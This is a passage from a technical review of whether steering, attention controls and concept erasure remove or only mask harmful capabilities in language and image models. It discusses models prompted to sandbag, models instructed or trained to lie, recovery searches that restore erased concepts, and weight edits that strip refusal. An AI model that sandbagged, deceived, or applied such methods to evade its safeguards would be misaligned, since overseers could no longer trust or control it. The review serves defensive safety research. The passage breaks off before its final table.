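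The outcome also depended on the harmless examples used to compute the vector. In the first set of results, these were harmless counterparts to the harmful questions. With general-purpose instructions instead, Llama-2-7B gave no unsafe responses in two of the three categories, but in the third, adult content, the rate fell only from 70 to 60 percent. The weights were the same in both cases, so the high rates in the first set reflect the choice of vector, not how deeply the model had learned the behaviour.

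Ghosh and colleagues describe their method as guiding the model towards regions of its activations that produce safe answers. They are describing redirection, which would produce zero unsafe responses if it succeeded, but removing the underlying skill could produce the same result. The questions can't distinguish the two because they are direct requests for harmful material, and nobody wrote them to get past the steering.

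Tests that could distinguish removal from suppression are rare. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks and found none that checked whether safeguards and other related behaviour held up under adversarial prompts or similar shifts. Even fewer studies steer a model away from a hazardous skill and then try to recover that skill with the steering still on. Such a test would have to score the skill itself, not just refusals. The belief account of steering implies that enough contrary context should overcome the addition of a steering vector, but it implies nothing about projecting a direction out.

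## What does changing a model's attention block, and what gets through?

Activation steering edits vectors that the model has already computed. Attention manipulation acts slightly earlier, by changing how much each token contributes to those vectors. A developer can use it to stop a forbidden word from influencing the rest of the computation, or to give an operator's instructions more influence. Either way, the edit applies only to the connections the developer selects.

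### One attention step with a token blocked

An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. For every token, each head uses its trained weights to compute three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Comparing the current token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the scores decide how much of each value the head copies into the current position. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, give the standard formula. For one current token with query q, it is

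score of token j = (q · key j) ÷ √d

weight of token j = exp(score of token j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

output = sum over all tokens of weight × value

where d is the number of entries in the query.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To block the first token, the software sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero. The other two weights become 2.72 ÷ 3.72 = 0.731 and 1 ÷ 3.72 = 0.269.

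The first token's value no longer enters this head's output. But the attention weights still have to sum to one, so the weights on the other two tokens roughly triple, which amplifies any forbidden content they carry. Suppose the first token carries a forbidden concept at strength 1, and an earlier layer has copied it into the second token at strength 0.4. Before the block, the head passes on 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0.4 = 0.763 of the concept. Afterwards it passes on 0.731 × 0.4 = 0.292, or 38 percent of what it passed on before.

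In an image generator, the text encoder does this copying before the image network starts. *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) argues that unsafe meaning therefore spreads across the whole prompt, and that controls which edit single words miss part of it.

Information can also travel through other heads and layers. Venkateswaran and Contractor raised attention to instructions in different parts of Llama 3.1 8B. Changing one head or all the heads in a single layer often made the model worse at following instructions. Changing one head across all layers helped, and changing every head in every layer worked best. They infer that information about the instructions is spread across the model. If the same is true of a forbidden concept, many heads can still carry it after it is blocked in a few.

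A developer could block attention to a word in every head and layer from the start, so that no other token copies information from it. The model would then run almost as if the word were absent, but its weights would still contain everything it had learned about the concept, and a different word could retrieve that knowledge.

### Weakening unsafe content in image models

Garg and Tiwari (2024), in *Attention Shift*, combine an attention change with a rewritten prompt. A language model first replaces unsafe words, for example turning a child's machine gun into a toy. The software then multiplies the weight of the safe word by ten. In a small test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they measured how closely the images matched the original unsafe prompt. The score fell from 29.6 to 26.0 for direct requests for nudity, from 30.3 to 27.0 for jailbreak prompts that did not name it, and only from 33.6 to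 32.1 for children with guns. The test can't show how much the attention change contributed, because the language model had already removed the unsafe words from the prompt.

SafeCtrl, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCtrl*, acts on regions of the picture instead of on words. Small added modules, trained separately from the frozen image network, estimate how unsafe each region looks as the picture forms. This gives a mask M between 0 and 1 for each region. A second module computes an alternative attention output from the same prompt, trained to favour safe images, and the software blends the two:

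new output = (1 − M) × original output + M × safe output

Where M is 0.9, a tenth of the original output still gets through. The network computes the original output in full before the software discards most of it, so it still has and uses the means of drawing the unsafe content. On the I2P prompts, which real users wrote, a nudity detector found 586 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 55 with SafeCtrl switched on. How well the images matched their prompts hardly changed.

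DTVI intervenes twice. It first removes unsafe directions from the whole encoded prompt, then edits the output of the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the picture. For each category of harm, Tan and colleagues compute a direction v from the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts, separately for each layer and denoising step. If the cross-attention output h points along v, the software subtracts twice that component:

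h' = h − 2(h · v)v

Projection would subtract the output's component along v once, leaving zero. Subtracting it twice reverses its sign, so a component of 3 becomes −3. The software does not change a component that is already negative.

Tan and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the percentage reduction in unsafe images from each part, on one list of sexual prompts from real users and two lists of adversarial prompts. A vision-language model judged which images were unsafe.

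| Part in use | I2P (real users) | MMA-Diffusion (adversarial) | P4D (adversarial) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded prompt only | 80.0 | 55.6 | 27.0 | 54.2 |
| Cross-attention only | 74.0 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 77.6 |
| Both | 94.7 | 97.5 | 86.7 | 93.0 |

The two parts worked about equally well on real users' prompts, but the cross-attention edit did far better on adversarial ones. This is probably because adversarial prompts disguise their meaning in the text encoding but must still produce unsafe features in the picture, where the edit can detect them. The full method was weaker against violence, cutting unsafe images from the Ring-A-Bell prompts by 62.4 percent.

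Newer image generators such as FLUX.1-dev are diffusion transformers, which process the prompt's words and patches of the image together in the same attention layers. In *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026) control such a model by rewriting its attention at every denoising step. They train a simple classifier to recognise attention patterns that go with unsafe images. During generation, their software records the model's attention and adjusts it in five small updates to lower the classifier's unsafe score, while keeping the attention close to a safe reference from the base model. It then reruns the denoising step with the adjusted attention.

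The test used a hard case, a FLUX model with an adapter (a small set of extra weights) trained to produce explicit images. The control reduced the share of images with detected nudity from 56.3 to 39.6 percent on I2P prompts and from 81.5 to 70.5 percent on adversarial prompts. Most of the adversarial prompts therefore still worked, even though nobody had adapted them to the control. The result depends heavily on how the images are judged. A vision-language model rated only 8.1 percent of the I2P images unsafe without the control, and 1.7 percent with it.

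### Strengthening instructions in language models

Developers of language models mostly manipulate attention for the opposite purpose, to give an instruction more influence. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, the earlier of two main methods. The user marks part of the prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every unmarked token by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. In the three-token example, marking the third token raises its weight from 0.090 to 0.908.

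PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's average score on four tasks by 22 points over prompting with worked examples. None of the tasks concerned safety, but one shows how attention can override a fact without deleting it. The prompt gave an old fact and a new one that replaced it, for example that a basketball player now plays baseball. The model favoured the new fact in 58.5 percent of cases with an ordinary prompt, and in 99.6 percent when the researchers marked the new fact. The old fact was still in the prompt, and PASTA had not changed any weights that might also store it.

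SpotLight, the method that Venkateswaran and Contractor developed, makes a gentler change. It sets a target for the share of attention that the instructions should receive and intervenes only when the actual share is lower. It then multiplies the instructions' weights by target ÷ current share and rescales, which gives

new share = target ÷ (1 + target − current share)

With a target of 0.1, the third token in the example rises from 0.090 to 0.099. The new share never exceeds the target.

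This difference in strength may explain why PASTA worked better on a few chosen heads than on all of them, as Zhang and colleagues found, whereas SpotLight worked best on all heads. If PASTA cut every token outside the emphasized text to a hundredth of its weight in every head, the model would have little of the user's question to work with.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight and PASTA on refusals, using seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to questions about them. On 2,000 harmful requests from a published set of jailbreaks, SpotLight increased refusals of any kind by 6.2 percent on average and refusals that used the exact phrase by 9.7 percent. SpotLight hardly changed how often the models answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous. With PASTA, two of the models refused all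 of these questions.

Raising SpotLight's target increased refusals further, but the models also refused more harmless questions, and an extreme target made their text incoherent. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that a target of 0.3 significantly reduced performance on an instruction-following test, and uses 0.1 instead.

These methods block nothing completely. The model still reads the harmful request, which it must do to recognise the topic as forbidden. The extra attention can help only by strengthening the instruction, which may not be very effective to begin with. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) found that a one-sentence safety instruction reduced the success rate of attacks on the small model Gemma 3 1B from 26.5 percent to 13.8 percent.

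Dherin and colleagues also use a mathematical result showing that, for any one token, the instruction affects the next feed-forward layer in the same way as a small change to that layer's weights would. This equivalent change differs from token to token and disappears when the instruction is removed, and the stored weights never change. Boosting attention to the instruction is equally temporary.

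### Tests with the control in place

There is less direct evidence on run-time attention controls than on negative guidance, system prompts or activation steering. Garg and Tiwari, Tan and colleagues, and Azam and colleagues all used prepared lists of prompts, and Azam and colleagues leave testing against attackers who adapt to their method for future work. The I2P prompts used to test SafeCtrl were not designed to defeat any control. None of these tests gives a recovered fraction.

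Researchers have begun to test attention controls for language models against adaptive attackers. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains gates to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the model will read. The gates redistribute each head's attention according to how far the model should trust each token. Earlier studies had found that a successful injection shifts particular heads' attention from the real instruction to the planted one. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) describes attack images that draw a vision-language model's attention away from its system prompt, and tests boosting the system prompt at run time as a defence.

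Both evaluations include attackers who adapt to the defence. *Heads of Security* cites an automated attack that succeeded almost every time against a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injection.

### Forget-Me-Not, the closest case with recovery data

Forget-Me-Not trains an image model's cross-attention layers to ignore a concept. It finds the vectors that represent the concept's name, measures how strongly the image attends to them, and adjusts the weights until that attention is close to zero. A run-time control that mutes a word blocks the same attention without changing the weights.

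Pham and colleagues included it in their recovery test, which searched for an input vector that would make the treated model draw the concept again. They did not have to adapt the search, as they did for negative guidance. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object, and the recovered fractions calculated from those percentages. It leaves out cassette players, which the original model could rarely draw, but the average includes them.

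| Object | Original model | After Forget-Me-Not | After recovery | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pump | 76.6 | 7.8 | 80.4 | 1.06 |
| Parachute | 96.2 | 2.0 | 93.4 | 0.97 |
| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 6.4 | 69.6 | 0.82 |
| Tench (a fish) | 79.6 | 0.4 | 60.6 | 0.76 |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 22.6 | 74.4 | 0.70 |
| French horn | 99.3 | 0.0 | 59.0 | 0.59 |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
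| Church | 79.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| English springer (a dog) | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Average of all ten | 77.9 | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.55 |

The average score for the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie rose from 0.3 to 47.0 percent. The original model scored 90.9 percent, so the recovered fraction was 0.52.

Gas pumps and parachutes came back almost completely, so the training had only disconnected their names from the concepts. The attention formula suggests how this can happen. The score depends on how well the picture's query matches the key computed from the input vector, so training can lower the match for the vectors of one name but leave it high for a different vector.

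The three zeros are harder to explain. The search recovered churches in 73 to 87 percent of images from three models treated with other methods, so churches aren't difficult for it in general. Forget-Me-Not may have destroyed the model's knowledge of churches or damaged the model more widely. Its published training scripts covered only people, so Pham and colleagues had to train the object models themselves, and the scores don't show whether the church model could still generate anything else. The search may also have missed a vector that would have worked. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, extra noise brought back a church after two input searches had failed.

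The successes probably apply to run-time controls more than the zeros do. A control that mutes a word during each run doesn't damage the weights, so it would leave intact whatever Forget-Me-Not may have destroyed. It would also have the same weakness, because a vector that doesn't match the muted word would still receive attention.

Controls that look for unsafe features in the image might be more reliable, since they don't depend on the user's wording. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues ran Forget-Me-Not on the I2P prompts, the detector still found 424 exposed body parts, compared with 55 for SafeCtrl. Many of those prompts never name nudity, so suppressing the word has little effect on the images they produce. SafeCtrl has not been tested against a search tailored to it.

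### Silencing the heads that carry out an instruction

Manipulating attention can also recover suppressed capabilities. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to sandbag by answering questions incorrectly. They then switched off selected attention heads without changing the prompt or weights.

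To choose the heads, they recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt for 400 questions, with both an honest prompt and the sandbagging prompt. They linked pairs of heads whose outputs varied together across questions and kept the strongest quarter of the links. They then sorted the heads into groups that were closely linked under the honest prompt. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their own group. This happened in all four models with each of four ways of forming the groups, and the drop was always larger than the change from rewording the honest prompt.

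The researchers then took the heads that had lost the most links and set their output to zero at the last token of the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two models with the fullest results. ARC tests grade-school science. The first column is the reported scores minus the reported gains. For the last column, the researchers trained small adjustments to the selected heads on four correct examples instead of setting their output to zero.

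| Model and test | Told to fail | Random heads silenced | Selected heads silenced | Selected heads adjusted by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.3 | 22.4 | 53.0 | 71.4 |
| Mistral-24B, WMDP | 24.8 | 22.2 | 45.5 | 60.7 |
| Mistral-24B, ARC | 16.5 | 14.1 | 60.5 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.3 | 27.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 30.3 | 28.1 | 61.3 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC | 17.8 | 16.9 | 81.5 | 89.1 |

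If the last column represents the models' full ability, silencing the selected heads recovered about 61% of the lost MMLU score in Mistral and 87% in Qwen. In all four models, silencing these heads led to higher MMLU scores than the average for each kind of random control, including heads from the same layers and heads with equally many links. It lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. On the full MMLU test of 13,228 questions, Mistral gained 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured links between heads, compared with 29 points in the table.

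Setting a head's output to zero can't supply a correct answer, so the knowledge must have reached the model's output through parts that were still running. At least some of the silenced heads were evidently helping to carry out the instruction to fail. Their outputs were slightly larger than those of random heads in the same layers, so they weren't idle. As the researchers silenced more of them, the residual stream moved closer to its state under the honest prompt and accuracy rose.

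This suggests that prompted sandbagging depends on a limited set of heads that act late in the prompt, after the model has read the question. It fits Le and colleagues' finding that changing one value at a few layers could restore most of the lost score. Niyigaba and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the loss of links causes sandbagging.

The result may not extend to other kinds of suppression. On Mistral and Qwen, prompts to refuse every question or to answer at random changed the links much less than the prompt to answer wrongly. Safety instructions usually require refusals, so they may work through different heads.

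Silencing attention heads had mixed results when training had built the suppression into the weights. On four such versions of Mistral, adding silencing to two prompt-based recovery methods raised their scores by at most 1.4 points. In one circuit-broken version, the better of these combinations reached 28.1 percent. In a separate comparison on that version, silencing the selected heads reached 36.8 percent, while adjusting them by training reached 39.2 percent. Silencing the same number of heads, chosen by how much their activations changed, reached only 4.3 percent, so recovery depended heavily on the choice of heads.

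## Is the suppressed content still represented inside the model?

The experiments that silenced attention heads gave indirect evidence that suppressed content is still present during a run. Researchers can look for it more directly with probes, which don't alter the run. Some studies probe for a topic that the prompt forbids, and others probe for the correct answer when the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly.

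### Probing for a forbidden concept

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They wrote 136 requests covering 17 categories of concept, including weapons, self-harm and fraud, and made five versions of each. For a request to describe an arctic environment, one version added nothing, one asked the model to include a white bear, and one told it not to mention a white bear. A fourth forbade the bear by description, as a large white mammal living in arctic regions, and the last forbade something unrelated, such as flowers.

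They gave these prompts to Llama-3.1-8B and discarded the runs in which the model mentioned a forbidden concept. They trained a linear probe for each concept at every layer, using separate sentences with and without the concept. The probes had an average AUC of 0.86 on the last token alone and 0.92 on an average over all tokens. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random example of the concept above a random non-example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

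The table shows the probes' average output, from 0 to 1, at the layer where forbidding the concept by name raised it most.

| Reading | Nothing added | Forbidden by name | Forbidden by description | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.366 |
| Average over tokens, layer 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.664 | 0.761 |

Forbidding the concept by name raised the score by 0.278 with the first reading and 0.632 with the second. The rise faded in later layers with the last-token reading but lasted through nearly the whole model with the average. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the instruction stops the model from expressing the concept but leaves it represented inside.

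### Reading the instruction or carrying the concept

The prompt introduces the concept, so the probe may just be detecting the instruction. The last-token result looks especially doubtful. In the published examples, the prompts that forbid the concept end with its name or description, while the prompt that requests it ends with the word "description". An early-layer probe on the last token therefore reads the concept in one case and an unrelated word in the other. This would explain why requesting the concept gave a slightly lower score than not mentioning it. It may also explain the fading, because the vector at the last position increasingly represents the next word of the answer.

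Averaging over tokens makes word order matter less, but the average includes the instruction. When Ramnauth and Scassellati read only the concept's own words, the score was already 0.802 at layer 0, the input before any layer has processed it, whether the prompt requested or forbade the concept. At the later layers they list for the forbidden concept, the score stayed between 0.82 and 0.88.

The prompts that describe the concept without naming it are meant to answer this objection. At the last layer of Llama, they still raised the score by 0.529, so the probe isn't simply matching the name. But words such as "white" and "arctic" also go with the concept, and any model that understands the description will represent what it describes. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated this experiment on two more models and found peak rises of 0.526 in Mistral-7B and 0.481 in Gemma-7B-IT. Mistral's peak was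 at layer 0, where the average contains only words that the model has not yet combined. Gemma's was at the last layer, where shared words explain the rise less well. The control can't show whether a model only understood the instruction or also carried the concept into its answer.

A cleaner test is to measure the activations while the model writes about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured the word's representation only on the tokens of the copied sentence. Most models still represented the word above the baseline when told not to think about it, though less strongly than when told to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation was gone by the final layer.

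Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 25 open-weight models in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. Most of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B, reduced their representation of the concept to about the level measured with no instruction. Much of the signal that Ramnauth and Scassellati found in the same Llama model therefore probably comes from the instruction. But copying a sentence leaves less room for a forbidden concept than describing the Arctic does, so a freer task might show a stronger trace.

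### Attention and leakage

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a concept's words received less attention on average when the prompt forbade the concept (about 1.0 percent) than when it requested it (1.2 percent), the opposite of what they expected. Some heads in the middle layers attended to these words more under the ban, by up to 6.8 percentage points. Differences in word order could contribute to this, so comparing the ban with a ban on something unrelated is more informative. That comparison showed no reliable average difference and a 5.3-point difference in the most affected head, but it used only seven pairs of prompts.

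They also looked for traces of the concept in the finished text. The model named the concept in 48.3 percent of runs when asked to include it and in 10.0 percent when the prompt had no added instruction. The rate was zero when the prompt banned the concept, whether by name or by description, but this may be only because they had discarded the runs that named it. Of the 408 runs for each version of the prompt, 375 remain for the ban by name and 380 for the ban by description. If all the missing runs broke the ban, the true rates were 8.1 and 6.9 percent.

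When the prompt banned a concept by name, the model's text was slightly closer in meaning to that concept (a similarity score of 0.285) than when nothing was added to the prompt (0.273). For example, when the prompt banned self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Ramnauth and Scassellati treat this as leakage. But the score was even higher (0.297) when the prompt banned something unrelated, so the small rise may come from having any ban in the prompt.

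Ramnauth and Scassellati did not find a general rebound, in which forbidding a concept makes it more active than requesting it does. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) did report a rebound in behaviour, with models becoming more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. It traced the effect to a few middle-layer attention heads that amplify the word. Some of the difference may arise because Ramnauth and Scassellati kept only runs in which the model obeyed, which are the cases where suppression worked best. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which used 2,500 prompts, found that forbidding a word lowered its probability when the model obeyed, but much less or not at all when it failed to obey.

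### Active concepts and retained capabilities

The presence or absence of a concept in a model's activations doesn't show whether the model retains the related capability. A model that must not mention knives keeps what it learned about them even if no probe can find knives in its activations, just as it keeps that knowledge while translating a poem about something else. A model can also represent a topic it knows little about, so a probe that detects the topic of nerve agents doesn't establish that the model knows how to make one.

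A test of whether a capability remains has to target that capability. With an image model, a tester can provide part of a picture and see whether the model completes the forbidden object. With a language model, a tester can use a probe to check whether the activations encode the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one.

### Probes of models told to answer falsely

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on the activations of models labeling statements true or false under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. The probes could predict the model's answer under all three, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Consistently reversed answers imply that the model used information about which statements were true. But because the probes detect the answer the model is about to give, they don't show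 whether it also represents the truth separately.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to separate the two. The system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing well until it lied in every rival trial tested. A probe trained to read the secret value in ally trials then had an AUC of 0.006 in rival trials at the final layer. This score, far below the chance level of 0.5, might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth.

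The probe's training data allow a simpler explanation. In ally trials, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could learn to read either one. In rival trials they are always opposite, so a probe that read the answer perfectly would score 0 when tested on the true value. A score of 0.006 for the true value is the same result as 0.994 for the answer. When Jayabahu trained probes on both kinds of trial, they read the true value from the same layer with an AUC of 1.000.

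The pattern was the same when only a system prompt told the model to deceive. With this instruction, Gemma-2-9B lied in 80 percent of rival trials, and the two kinds of probe scored 0.015 and 1.000. Small choices in training a probe can also reverse its result. On one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. One was trained on that version of the prompt and the other on a different version.

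The perfect scores are weaker evidence of retained knowledge than they look. Training on both kinds of trial gave the probe about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In a variant where the model had to work out the value, the probe's accuracy stayed at chance through layer 16, and none of the models deceived reliably. Dingeto's sandbagging test is better evidence about learned knowledge because its prompts don't reveal which option is correct.

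A probe can decode the truth from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use that information to choose its answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether a model instructed to deceive used the information by removing a truth probe's direction from the residual stream at layer 20, which flipped the model's answer for 18.1 percent of statements. Removing 16 of a sparse autoencoder's 16,384 features, chosen because they both aligned with the probe and strongly affected the answer, flipped 12.1 percent. Removing the 16 features that aligned best with the probe flipped only 6.8 percent, and removing random features flipped 0.7 percent. The model therefore uses some of the information the probe decodes, but a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to whether it affects the answer.

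### When the model doesn't use what a probe can read

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, found a clearer gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. They trained small transformers to predict labels for 16 ordered positions. In most sequences the label changes once, but in some it later changes back, and the model has to infer from the examples when this second pattern applies. A probe could read from the residual stream how strongly the examples favoured the second pattern.

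Adding to the residual stream along the probe's direction did not change when the models switched to the second pattern. Adding along a different direction, in which the activations vary with the evidence, made them switch earlier or later, but random additions of the same size did not.

The two directions can differ because a good probe also cancels noise. Suppose an activation is (s + 10n, n), where s is the signal and n is noise. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting ten times the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −10). But when s rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). If a later layer reads only the first number, it responds fully to s, but adding a unit vector along the probe's direction changes that number by only about 0.1. A model can therefore use a signal even if adding to its activations along the probe's direction has no effect.

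Two details make the contrast in the experiment less clean. Li, Chen and colleagues set the size of each addition by how much it changed the probe's reading. The effective direction was almost at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine 0.03 to 0.06), so additions along it had to be about 17 to 33 times as long to change the reading by the same amount. Also, no direction met the criterion for effectiveness they had set in advance, which was that a small dose had to shift the switch by at least one step.

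They then trained some of these models further without any examples of the second pattern. These models switched 6.4 steps later than an ideal predictor, but the probe still explained 84 percent of the variation in the evidence, compared with 90 percent in models whose further training had included such examples. The largest addition along the effective direction cut the delay to 3.1 steps but also made the models switch on sequences that didn't call for it, so it did not cleanly restore the original behaviour.

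The same study found a similar gap in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompt let the models pay for a richer predictor. At 53 to 65 percent of the points where paying was the best choice, the models' own predictions had already moved towards the second pattern, but ten of the thirteen models never paid at any of these points.

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether information can be decoded from a model and whether the model uses it. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by two hidden variables, then trained them further on a task in which only one variable mattered. To measure use, they compared the model's decisions on pairs of sequences that differed only in the irrelevant variable.

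After training on example answers, the irrelevant variable's effect on the decision fell to 15 percent of its original size, but information about the variable that helps predict the next token was still 98 percent as decodable as before. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model reached the same reward and left the variable's effect on the decision intact. Training ten times longer with heavy weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, made some of the information almost disappear, but only information that neither the task nor next-token prediction needed.

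Information can also be decodable but hard for further training to use. In one network, the irrelevant variable's contribution to the variation in the activations had shrunk 200-fold, yet a linear probe still recovered 93 percent of the variable's variation. But when Li, Zheng and colleagues trained a new output layer to use the variable, it learned no faster than one attached to an untrained network. A capability could therefore return slowly during retraining even if a probe can read the relevant information almost perfectly.

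### A feature hidden behind a threshold

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) uses a network small enough to trace how a suppressed feature survives. The network compresses the strengths of 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs all 16 from them. To produce each output, it computes a score, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero.

The bias can hide a feature without changing the score. Suppose the score is 0.3 when a feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.5, both sums are negative, so the output is zero in both cases. With a bias of −0.1, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so the output again depends on whether the feature is present.

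Samanta and colleagues trained the output side of 100 networks to suppress one feature and kept the compression fixed. The AUC for detecting the feature from its output fell to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the original bias, raised it to 0.815. In a matched set of 30 networks, the AUC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with the bias restored, a recovered fraction of 0.91. However, restoring the bias changes one of the network's parameters, which isn't allowed in a recovery test. Detection was also still far from perfect, as the set of 100 networks detected 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained the feature at a false alarm rate of about 1 percent.

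A larger output alone would have been misleading evidence of recovery. When the researchers instead made negative scores positive, the suppressed output grew, but the AUC fell to 0.159 because the output now responded more strongly when the feature was absent than when it was present. A convincing recovery test therefore has to include cases where the feature is absent and the output should not respond.

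Samanta and colleagues point out that keeping the compression fixed guaranteed the feature's survival in that set-up. The feature weakened in other set-ups. In networks with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias brought the AUC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. When they also let the compression train at full speed, the size of the feature's contribution to the four numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

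Training only the other 15 outputs weakened the suppressed feature almost as much. All the features share the same four numbers, so the suppressed one interferes with the reconstruction of the rest, and training reduces that interference. When the feature never appeared in the inputs during this training, its contribution stayed at 0.2. Conditioning-channel controls don't train the model, so they can't weaken a stored feature this way.

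Even the weakened features had not vanished. After training on the other outputs, a more flexible probe built from decision trees still detected the feature with an AUC of 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding slight random noise to the four numbers lowered the AUC to 0.506, while the same noise before suppression had lowered it only to 0.915.

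## Does fine-tuning bring a suppressed behaviour back?

Fine-tuning matters most when the developer has built a control into the weights. Developers have a reason to do this when they publish a model, because people who run it on their own computers can leave out a steering vector or negative prompt. A control in the weights is part of the model they download. But users often train a downloaded model further, and this could bring the suppressed behaviour back even if nobody intends it.

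Fine-tuning can also defeat a control outside the weights, such as a system prompt that a provider keeps in place while letting customers train a hosted model. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few correct answers and tested them under a prompt that told them to answer wrongly. Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 24.3 to 68.1 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 27.3 to 63.6 percent, although the Qwen results varied widely between trials. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so a few answers can't have supplied the knowledge needed for these gains.

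### Writing a control into the weights

Projection is the easiest control to build in. A layer adds to the residual stream by multiplying an internal vector z by an output matrix W, so its contribution is Wz. Projecting a direction d of length one out of that contribution gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − d(dᵀW))z

The bracket on the right doesn't depend on the input, so a developer can compute it once and store it as the new matrix:

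W' = W − d(dᵀW)

The row dᵀW gives how strongly each entry of z contributes to the output along d. If W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and d = (1, 0), then dᵀW is (2, 1) and W' has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). For z = (1, 1), the original matrix gives (3, 3) and the new one gives (0, 3), which is also the result of projecting d out during the run. If the developer changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, no layer can write along d.

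A steering vector that the software adds to every input can't be built into a matrix, because multiplying z = (0, 0) by any matrix gives (0, 0), while adding αd gives αd. Some layers also add a trained constant, called a bias, which could include αd, but many current models, including Llama, have no biases in these layers.

Negative guidance requires training instead of a single calculation. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, train an image network so that its prediction for an unwanted description becomes

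e − λ(n − e)

where e is the original network's prediction for an empty prompt, n is its prediction for the unwanted description, and λ sets the strength. The trained network then steers away from the concept without any guidance against it at run time. A developer can build in a system prompt in a similar way, by training the model to give the same answers without the prompt as it gave with it.

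### The edit stays but the behaviour returns

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal of harmful requests in five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They did this by writing projections into the models' weights, which also made the models less safe, and then trained them further. Refusal is only a stand-in for a capability, because it is a decision about whether to answer and takes a stock sentence instead of specialised knowledge. The experiment can still show whether ordinary training undoes a projection in the weights.

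In the three Llama models, they removed the refusal direction completely. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they reduced it by a different amount at each layer, chosen to suppress refusals while changing harmless answers as little as possible. They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, ran for 1,024 steps on a general set of instructions. They estimated that about 0.1 percent of the example answers were refusals. Reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps, in which a second model scored the edited model's answers and gave harmful ones low scores.

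The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused. For the last column, Glass and colleagues gave the original models the same supervised fine-tuning.

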